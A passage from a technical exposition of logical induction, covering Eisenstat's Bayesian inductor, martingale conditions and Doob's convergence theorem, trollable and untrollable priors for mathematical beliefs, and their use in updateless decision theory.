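Suppose tomorrow's list turns out to be L. By the first constraint, her new probability for a small sentence φ is L(φ). By the second, L(φ) is what she gave φ today, conditional on that list. So

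P_(n+1)(φ) = P_n(φ given Q_(n+1) = L),

and the change is a Bayesian update. Her evidence is the list itself, even if all that happened overnight was a long calculation.

### Balancing the probabilities

For coherent probabilities, deference implies the martingale condition, which is what the fourth constraint states. Suppose φ costs 0.5 today, and tomorrow's list will be either A, which gives φ 0.8, or B, which gives it 0.4. If A has probability p, then

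0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.5,

so p = 0.25. Multiplying out gives her probability for each combination:

| | List A arrives | List B arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ is true | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| φ is false | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

If A arrives, Bayes' theorem gives φ a probability of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8, as it should. By her own probabilities, A is four times as likely to arrive if φ is true as if it is false. Eisenstat works back to these likelihoods from the new probabilities, whereas a Bayesian usually starts with the likelihoods and calculates the new probability from them.

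If the lists gave φ 0.8 and 0.6, no value of p would work, because every average of the two is above 0.5. With more than one sentence, it isn't enough for each price to lie between tomorrow's extremes. Suppose another sentence, ψ, also costs 0.5 today, and A gives it 0.3 and B gives it 0.7. To match the price of φ, A must have probability 0.25, which would put ψ at 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6. To match the price of ψ, A must have probability 0.5, so no single probability for A matches both prices.

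A third possible list, C, removes the conflict if it gives φ 0.4 and ψ 0.3:

| | Probability | Price of φ | Price of ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| List B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| List C | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Today's list must be a weighted average of tomorrow's possible lists, with the same weights for every sentence. On a plot of the price of φ against the price of ψ, each list is a point, and today's point must lie inside the triangle with corners A, B and C. When A and B were the only possible lists, today's point failed the condition because it was not on the line between them.

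If a sentence is large today and becomes small tomorrow, its price today is not yet fixed, so the equation is used in the other direction, to calculate the price from the weights. If A, B and C give such a sentence 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, its price today is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

A program can find suitable weights, since they solve finitely many linear equations. But the calculation is enormous, because ten sentences priced to the nearest tenth already allow about 26 billion lists of prices, including incoherent ones.

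### The claims for the construction

Demski and colleagues claim that P is still a logical inductor and that each of its daily changes is a Bayesian update. They base the first claim on P's agreement with Q on small sentences, but they don't prove it in full. In particular, they don't work out how quickly the rounding must improve. They also note that Q's deductive process has to list "Q_n = L" once L has appeared, because P treats this sentence as something learned. The sentence is too long to matter on day n, but it will eventually count as small.

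The second and fourth constraints make the reasoner's expected net update exactly zero every day, not only in the limit, so the successive prices of each small sentence form a martingale under her own probabilities.

Sentences about their own prices, like those in the earlier examples, seem to make exact deference impossible. Let λ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own rounded price on day m is below 0.5, and suppose that L gives it 0.499. If Q_m = L, then λ is true, because its price in L is below 0.5. Yet the second constraint sets the probability of λ given Q_m = L at 0.499 instead of 1. If the reasoner thinks L possible, she therefore gives some probability to "Q_m = L and not-λ", although Γ refutes it.

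The constraints allow this because they require only propositional coherence, and refuting the sentence also takes some arithmetic. Traders can't correct the mistake while the sentence is too long for them to write. In exchange for exact deference, P's probabilities therefore fail to reflect some simple logical consequences of its own evidence.

The constraints also don't depend on Q being a logical inductor. Suppose Q were replaced with a program whose price for "the nth digit of π is even" moves towards 0 if the digit is even and towards 1 if it is odd. Its lists could still be propositionally coherent, since it takes arithmetic, not just the form of these sentences, to show which are true. P would defer to those lists just as completely, and each change would still count as a Bayesian update. The construction therefore doesn't show that the later lists deserve trust. The reason to trust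 them is that Q satisfies the logical induction criterion, which supports that trust only in the long run.

### Certainty that prices will not change

Demski and colleagues themselves object to the construction because P can satisfy the balancing equation by giving probability 1 to tomorrow's list being the same as today's. The equation then only requires today's prices to equal themselves.

If the probability of φ then moves from 0.5 to 0.8, the reasoner has to condition on a list to which she gave probability 0, and Bayes' theorem gives 0/0. The second constraint still sets the new probability at 0.8, but only by stipulation, so it is hard to see what makes the change Bayesian.

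Her beliefs about small sentences would probably contradict this certainty too. "The price of φ will be different tomorrow" can be a small sentence, and if prices keep changing, traders will profit from buying such sentences until their prices are high. A logical inductor may be certain on finitely many days that its prices won't move, but it must eventually learn that they do. She could then give probability 0.9 to the claim that the price of φ will change, while giving probability 1 to a complete list in which it stays the same.

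In an ordinary logical inductor this wouldn't matter, since the criterion doesn't constrain large sentences. But Eisenstat's construction is meant to specify reasonable beliefs about large sentences. Demski and colleagues conclude that his constraints are incomplete and that others could be added.

The equation also permits the opposite mistake, in which the reasoner is certain that tomorrow's list will settle every question she now has a price for. This is possible because any coherent list is a weighted average of lists that give every sentence either 0 or 1. If φ's price is 0.5 today, she would think it equally likely to go to 0 or 1 tomorrow.

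Another natural constraint is that her probabilities for whole lists agree with her small beliefs about individual prices. If "φ will cost more than 0.7 tomorrow" costs 0.25, the lists that price φ above 0.7 should have total probability 0.25. This constraint would rule out both extreme solutions whenever the small beliefs are sensible.

However, it can conflict with exact balance. Suppose again that φ costs 0.5 today and will cost 0.8 or 0.4 tomorrow, but that the small sentence "φ will cost 0.8" has a price of 0.3. The small beliefs then imply an expected price of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, while balance requires 0.5. For a logical inductor the gap shrinks to 0 over time, but the two constraints may be incompatible on any given day, so a workable version would have to let one of them hold only approximately.

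Demski and colleagues also propose a version without rounding. Each exact list may then have probability 0, so they condition on tomorrow's list being close to L instead of equal to it. They replace the sum with an integral over all lists L of

P_n(Q_(n+1) is within ε of L) × P_n(φ given that Q_(n+1) is within ε of L),

and let ε go to 0. They measure closeness by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two probability distributions with their midpoint. For a single sentence priced at 0.8 on one list and 0.4 on the other, the midpoint is 0.6. One calculates how much information, in bits, someone would lose on average by using 0.6 when the right figure was 0.8, does the same for 0.4, and averages the results. This gives about 0.12 bits. Between 0.8 and 0.79 it is only about 0.0001.

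The formula needs a correction if its integral is read as an ordinary one. As ε shrinks, so does the probability that tomorrow's list is within ε of any given L, and the integral goes to 0 instead of P_n(φ). Dividing the integrand by the volume of the region within ε of L would fix this. It would not exclude the trivial solution, since a reasoner can still be certain that tomorrow's list will be very close to today's.

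### Letting a later self decide

Demski and colleagues want to use the construction in updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. They illustrate this with counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so the updateless agent pays.

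This is risky advice for a logical inductor, because its early prices can be almost anything. An agent that always did what it would have committed to on day 1 could act on nonsense forever. In a variant of the example, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay only if the chance of heads now seems below 10/11. If it instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of calculations in the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to.

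To compare policies, such an agent needs a set of possible observations, each with a probability. This set is obvious for coin tosses, but a logical inductor's beliefs also change as it thinks, and sensor readings don't account for those changes. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation, so a policy gives an action for every possible set of beliefs. The sentences that describe these sets are too large for an ordinary inductor to give them meaningful probabilities, but the Bayesian inductor can.

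The earlier example shows how an agent could use these probabilities to decide whether to leave a choice to its later self. Suppose it can make an even $1 bet for or against φ. At today's price of 0.5, either bet is worth nothing. If list A arrives tomorrow, betting on φ will be worth $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60. If B arrives, betting against it will be worth $0.60 − $0.40 = $0.20. Leaving the decision until tomorrow is therefore worth

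0.25 × $0.60 + 0.75 × $0.20 = $0.30.

As in Good's theorem, the agent never expects to lose by waiting if waiting is free. How much it would pay to wait depends on the probabilities it gives to the lists. It would pay nothing if it were certain that prices wouldn't change, and up to $1 if it were certain that tomorrow would settle φ. All three valuations satisfy the balancing equation, so the missing constraints matter a great deal in determining what waiting is worth.

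The agent also has to estimate what would happen if it followed a given policy, so it must extend its small beliefs about the consequences of actions to large sentences. Demski and colleagues suggest two constraints that might help. One is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. The other, which they credit to Martín Soto, is that an agent should believe each instance of a claim about all numbers at least as strongly as the claim itself, even when the instance is a large sentence. They conjecture that some version of these constraints would make updateless decision theory workable for agents with logical uncertainty.

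They hope to use such a theory to show when an agent would keep its own decision procedure. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that finding such results is mainly a matter of finding conditions for trust. *Understanding Trust* sketches a proof that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent knows what rule its later self will use to choose, but not what it will choose. The proof assumes, among other things, that each modification fixes only one other choice and that the consequences depend only on what the agent does. The most demanding assumption is that the agent values "I will take whichever action is best" at least as highly as the best specific action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. An unreviewed web manuscript from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience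 Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to undervalue its unknown choice by some amount. It argues that over many rounds of the same problem the average shortfall goes to 0, so any preference for self-modification also vanishes on average. The shortfall can still be large on infinitely many rounds if those rounds become rare enough. The argument relies on Eisenstat's construction, and it also needs either further assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to each other or an agent that keeps trying every combination of them.

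An earlier forum post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, assumed that the value of "I take an action" equals the value of the action the agent actually takes, and gave an example where this fails. An agent plays matching pennies against a predictor who always wins. Looking back, the agent sees that the other side of the coin would have won each time, so it learns to expect 0.5 from heads and 0.5 from tails. But it expects 0 from "whichever side I choose", because it knows that it always loses. The assumption holds for an agent that instead conditions on its own choice, because that agent expects 0 from all three.

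## What the martingale condition guarantees about convergence on logical facts

If a reasoner's successive probabilities for φ form a martingale under its own probabilities, Doob's convergence theorem implies that it must give probability 1 to their converging. The theorem applies to the prices of small sentences in Eisenstat's Bayesian inductor, which form a martingale in the same way.

### The upcrossing bound

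The proof counts upcrossings, which are rises from below one level to above a higher one. After U upcrossings, the earlier trader that buys φ below 0.4 and sells above 0.6 is at least 0.2U − 0.4 dollars ahead. Zhou (2023) gives the general form of this inequality in lecture notes on the theorem.

If the prices form a martingale, the reasoner expects each day's price change to be zero, so she expects every such strategy to break even. Therefore 0.2 × E[U] − 0.4 is at most 0, and E[U] is at most 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. She expects no more than two rises from below 0.4 to above 0.6, however long she goes on thinking.

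She can also bound the chance that the price rises many times from below 0.4 to 0.6. When the price is below 0.4, the chance that it ever reaches 0.6 is at most 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3, since otherwise her expectation of the later price would exceed the current price. The chance of ten or more rises is therefore at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, and the chance of infinitely many is 0. The same argument works for every other pair of levels, so she is certain that the price will converge.

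The martingale condition limits this profit only in the reasoner's expectation, averaged over everything she thinks might happen. The convergence proof for logical inductors instead uses a limit on what the trader can gain in any plausible world, given the proofs that arrive. The resulting bound on actual rises can be far weaker, as with the 61,000 calculated earlier for the tenth trader on the algorithm's list, but it holds for the prices the program actually produces.

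### Certainty of convergence without convergence

Suppose a reasoner thinks a coin has some fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, she gives heads on the next toss a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2). These probabilities form a martingale, and she is certain they will converge. But suppose the tosses come up as 1 head, 10 tails, 100 heads, 1,000 tails and so on. Her probability for heads is 0.90 after the 100 heads and 0.09 after the 1,000 tails, and it keeps swinging like this forever. This is consistent with Doob's theorem because she gave this infinite sequence probability 0.

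According to Nielsen and Wofsey, Skyrms concluded from the theorem that a reasoner who satisfies the martingale condition cannot be a complete sceptic about regularities in nature, because she must expect her own beliefs to settle down. That expectation can be wrong, as in the coin example, where she expects regularity and doesn't find it.

The problem is worse for logical facts, because a theorem prover lists proofs in one fixed order, and a reasoner may well give that order probability 0.

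The probabilities also need not converge to the truth. A result of Paul Lévy gives a Bayesian more than Doob's theorem does: if her evidence will eventually settle φ, she is certain that her probability for φ will go to 1 if φ is true and to 0 if it is false. This certainty is relative to her own prior and doesn't guarantee that she is right. The martingale condition alone doesn't imply even this certainty, as the backwards forecaster shows.

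### The trollable mathematician

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how badly a Bayesian can do when a "troll" picks true theorems for her to learn in an unhelpful order.

Suppose a reasoner gives φ and ψ probability 0.5 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of truth values has probability 0.25. If she learns that φ implies ψ, she rules out the case where φ is true and ψ is false. The three remaining cases have a total probability of 0.75, and φ is true in only one of them, so its probability falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Demski gives a real example, the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who learns that this follows from the axiom of choice may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

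The troll can repeat the step with new sentences ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, halving the odds of φ each time. To raise the odds of φ instead, it shows her that not-φ implies a doubtful sentence χ, which halves the odds of not-φ. In this table, every ψ and χ starts at probability 0.5 and is independent of the other sentences.

| She learns | Her probability for it beforehand | New probability of φ |
|---|---|---|
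| φ implies ψ₁ | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| φ implies ψ₂ | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| φ implies ψ₃ | 9/10 | 1/9 |
| not-φ implies χ₁ | 5/9 | 1/5 |
| not-φ implies χ₂ | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| not-φ implies χ₃ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| not-φ implies χ₄ | 3/4 | 2/3 |

Her probabilities form a martingale throughout. Before the first step, she thought there was a 3/4 chance that φ's probability would move to 1/3 and a 1/4 chance that the implication would prove false, which would have moved it to 1, so the average is 0.5. She gave the whole run in the table a probability of about 9 per cent, and each further trip down to 1/9 and back to 2/3 divides that probability by 16. She is therefore certain that the swings will stop, but they continue because the troll shows her only theorems and the implications never prove false.

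The troll needs a supply of theorems that she doubts. To lower her probability for φ, it looks for a theorem t with P(t given φ) of at most 1/2. If there were none, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given φ, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. Calculating this probability would then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. So the troll is sure to find a suitable t by going through the theorems one by one. It then shows her "φ implies t", which is a theorem because t is.

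The argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes these assumptions:

- A program can compute her probabilities.
- They are coherent as far as propositional logic goes.
- She gives no theorem probability 0, and φ starts strictly between 0 and 1.
- She conditions on the theorem itself, and not on the fact that someone chose to show it to her.

These are enough to drive φ's probability as low or as high as the troll likes. To keep the swings going forever, the troll also needs a sentence whose probability never gets stuck at 0 or 1. Demski proves that such sentences exist for a related reasoner, who conditions on "t is provable" and accepts that whatever is provable is true. In that version the troll doesn't have to hide any theorems and instead inserts extra ones into an existing list. At the nth insertion it halves the odds of the first n suitable sentences at least n times each,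 then doubles them at least n times each, so some probabilities repeatedly come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Demski later wrote in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* that this second model of a bounded reasoner was highly questionable.

Even if beliefs about independent sentences hardly matter, the troll can also manipulate the probability of a sentence that a later proof will settle, so the reasoner may be almost certain of something false until it is refuted. This can happen without a troll, and Demski's main worry was that a reasoner's own theorem prover might happen to prove theorems in a misleading order.

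### Predictable trolls

In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski sketches an argument that it doesn't help her to learn how the troll picks its theorems so that she can expect each one and hardly update when it comes. The troll can list all the theorems t₁, t₂, t₃, … and show her "φ implies t₁", "φ implies t₂" and so on, without searching for theorems that she doubts.

After n steps, the odds of φ have been multiplied by

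P(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ given φ).

Suppose this product stayed above some positive number. A program could then toss coins to draw a truth value for every sentence according to her probabilities, and it would have a positive chance of producing a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. That is impossible, as the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor showed. The product therefore goes to 0, and so does her probability for φ. Demski gives the argument for the reasoner who learns that theorems are provable, but it also works for one who learns the theorems themselves.

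The troll may be a far simpler program than the reasoner. More computing power helps her only if she proves the theorems before the troll shows them, in an order that doesn't depend on the troll. Otherwise, Demski concludes, she has to give up computability, coherence or the ability to become certain of simple patterns. A logical inductor gives up coherence, in that its prices don't have to be coherent on any given day. They still converge whatever order the theorems arrive in, because the convergence theorem covers every deductive process, including one that a troll has arranged.

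Demski argued that a reasoner who changes her mathematical beliefs by anything other than conditioning might want to replace her method with one that conditions, even though the replacement would be easier to troll. A participant in a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that the problem came from ignoring where the information came from. For example, someone shown only red balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether she thinks the person showing them is picking at random or picking red ones.

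### Eisenstat's prior

Eisenstat found a way to use this idea. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, meaning an initial set of probabilities, that treats the theorems as random draws. It starts from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance, and builds an infinite list as follows:

1. Draw a sentence from μ.
2. If it contradicts the list so far by propositional logic alone, discard it and draw again.
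3. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 1.

The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ appears somewhere on the list. At every stage, φ or its negation has a positive chance of coming next, so one of them is certain to appear eventually. When the reasoner learns her nth theorem, she conditions on that theorem being the nth sentence on the list. A program can compute the resulting probabilities to any desired precision.

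While φ is consistent with the list so far, its probability is at least μ(φ), because φ might be the next sentence drawn. Similarly, its probability is at most 1 − μ(not-φ) while not-φ is consistent with the list. If μ(φ) and μ(not-φ) are both 0.01, no sequence of theorems can push the probability of φ outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99 without settling φ.

Suppose now that ψ is a much longer sentence, with μ(ψ) = μ(not-ψ) = 0.00001, and that the troll announces "φ implies ψ". Leaving aside sentences that mention both, the chance that ψ or its negation comes up before φ or its negation is about one in a thousand. So φ is almost always settled first, and the implication then matters only for ψ. The two ways of learning it give different results:

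| | φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conditioning on "φ implies ψ" being true | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Conditioning on its being the next sentence on the list | about 0.50 | about 0.75 |

Both updates are Bayesian, but they condition on different evidence. Under Eisenstat's prior, "φ implies ψ" is about twice as likely to come next if φ and ψ are both true as if φ is false. This makes up for the probability φ loses when the cases where φ is true and ψ is false are ruled out.

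The same idea explains why her probabilities converge. If the announcements never settle a sentence φ, we can choose a finite set of sentences with so much of the total weight that φ or its negation will almost certainly be drawn before any sentence outside the set. According to a comment on the post, keeping the chance that an outside sentence is drawn before φ below ε/2, while φ is still possible, requires the set to have a total weight above 1 − μ(φ) × ε/2. With μ(φ) = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.9995.

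A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day the announcements have ruled out every combination that they ever will. Later theorems can then affect the probability of φ only through sentences outside the set, and these rarely come up in time to matter. A large enough set makes the remaining changes as small as one likes.

The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears, not on the order in which she hears them. If she hears all the theorems of Γ, the limit is a coherent distribution over the complete consistent extensions of Γ.

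The reasoner's beliefs converge even when the list comes from a theorem prover for Peano arithmetic, but this needed its own proof because Doob's theorem could not have shown it. Doob's theorem guarantees convergence only with probability 1 under the prior, and Eisenstat's prior assigns probability 1 to the list eventually settling every sentence. The theorem prover never outputs an independent sentence or its negation, so the prior assigns probability 0 to what actually happens.

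The protection is limited. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a value above 0.01. The troll may still be able to swing the probabilities of all the others across almost the whole range before they settle. The prior also never adjusts to the troll's strategy. After a thousand theorems chosen to count against φ, it still assigns probabilities as if the next one were an ordinary draw from μ. In the same discussion, Demski calls logical induction "still the gold standard" because of its other properties.

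### Learning which rules the theorems follow

A reasoner who checks a thousand outputs of a program and finds them all true should come to trust the next one. A reasoner using Eisenstat's prior can't learn to do this. Giving some probability to "everything this program lists is true" could remedy this, but the prior's probabilities would no longer be computable in a known time. The program may list sentences indefinitely, and nobody can say in advance when it will reach φ or its negation.

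In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel replaces such lists with rules that a program can check quickly. Each rule is a program that accepts or rejects a finite list of sentences within a time limit. To express trust in program p, for example, a rule can reject any list that contains both "p outputs s" and not-s. The prior keeps a growing pool of randomly chosen rules and uses them to extend its list:

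1. Draw a sentence s, and ask each rule in the pool whether it accepts s and whether it accepts not-s as the next entry.
2. Remove every rule that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Add s or not-s at random, with chances in proportion to the weight of the rules that favour each.
4. Remove the rules that favoured the other one.

As real theorems arrive, the rules they violate drop out of the pool and the rest stay. Appel argues that the prior would eventually learn every rule the theorems obey, provided a program can check it within the time limit, but calls this part of the argument "handwaving".

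Appel also found a problem with how the prior, which no longer requires propositional consistency, was meant to learn it from a rule such as "reject any list that contains a, b, 'a and b imply not-φ' and φ". The list may already contain some premises that imply not-φ and others that imply φ. The rule then rejects both φ and not-φ, and is removed from the pool. The prior therefore becomes nearly certain that a rule which has always held will fail one day. Appel considered letting the list stop at such a point and rescaling the probabilities, but the post contains no proof that this gives a coherent limit.

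### An inductor that defers to another

Unlike Eisenstat's prior, his Bayesian inductor P conditions on the price lists of another inductor, Q, and never directly on a theorem. A troll can choose the order in which Q's deductive process lists theorems, but cannot make Q's prices swing forever, because Q's traders would profit from the swings. The trolling argument would still apply to P's probabilities on a single day if someone conditioned them directly on chosen theorems, provided those probabilities met the argument's assumptions.

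Assuming that P is a logical inductor, as Demski and colleagues claim, its guarantees come from two places.

| Property | From the criterion | From the martingale condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prices converge on the proofs that actually arrive | Yes | No |
| Theorems go to 1 and refutable sentences to 0 | Yes | No |
| Expected change is exactly zero every day | Only in the limit | Yes |
| At most two expected rises from below 0.4 to above 0.6 | No | Yes |
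| A known day by which a price has settled | No | No |
| The truth about independent sentences | No | No |

P doesn't need the martingale condition to converge, since an ordinary logical inductor converges without satisfying it exactly. Similarly, in ordinary probability theory, Nielsen and Wofsey cite work from the 1970s showing that a reasoner can be certain her beliefs will converge under a weaker condition, that they are "martingales in the limit".

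The condition adds a consistent set of expectations about P's own future prices, and these expectations are only as good as the probabilities P gives to Q's possible lists. In the example from Demski and colleagues where P gives probability 1 to prices never changing, the expected number of rises is zero. With less extreme probabilities, the upcrossing bound could serve as a test. Thirty rises from below 0.4 to above 0.6 would have a probability of at most (2/3)³⁰, about five in a million, so a reasoner who saw them would have good reason to think her probabilities for the lists were wrong.

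Doob's theorem wouldn't cover the actual future even if the probabilities for the lists were sensible. Suppose P's day-1 probabilities are coherent and a program can compute them for all sentences. If they gave positive probability to the sequence of lists that Q will produce, then conditioning on that sequence would make every theorem certain, because the prices of theorems go to 1. The day-1 probabilities would then give a positive chance to all the theorems being true together, which the argument about predictable trolls rules out. So P must give probability 0 to the sequence that occurs. P's prices converge along that sequence because of the logical induction criterion.

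The martingale condition does allow one kind of statement about how fast prices settle. If φ starts at 0.5, the expected squares of its price changes over successive periods add up to at most 0.25. So among any 250 successive periods chosen in advance, however long, at least one has an expected squared change of at most 0.001. By another of Doob's inequalities, the chance that the price strays by 0.1 or more from its value at the start of that period is at most 10 per cent. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) derives bounds of this type, called rates of metastability, for Doob's theorem and several harder ones. They guarantee that a long period in which the price probably moves little will occur by a known date, but the price may move again afterwards. For example, it could stay at 0.5 for a billion days and then jump to 0.9. The chances in these bounds also come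 from the reasoner's own probabilities for the lists, so they are unreliable if those probabilities are poor.

The evidence never decides an independent sentence, so Lévy's result does not imply that the sentence's price will converge to 1 or 0. As shown earlier, two logical inductors over the same theory can settle on different prices for it, such as 0.5 and 0.8. If both are propositionally coherent, Eisenstat's construction can turn each into a Bayesian inductor. Each will then defer completely to its own future prices while disagreeing with the other forever.
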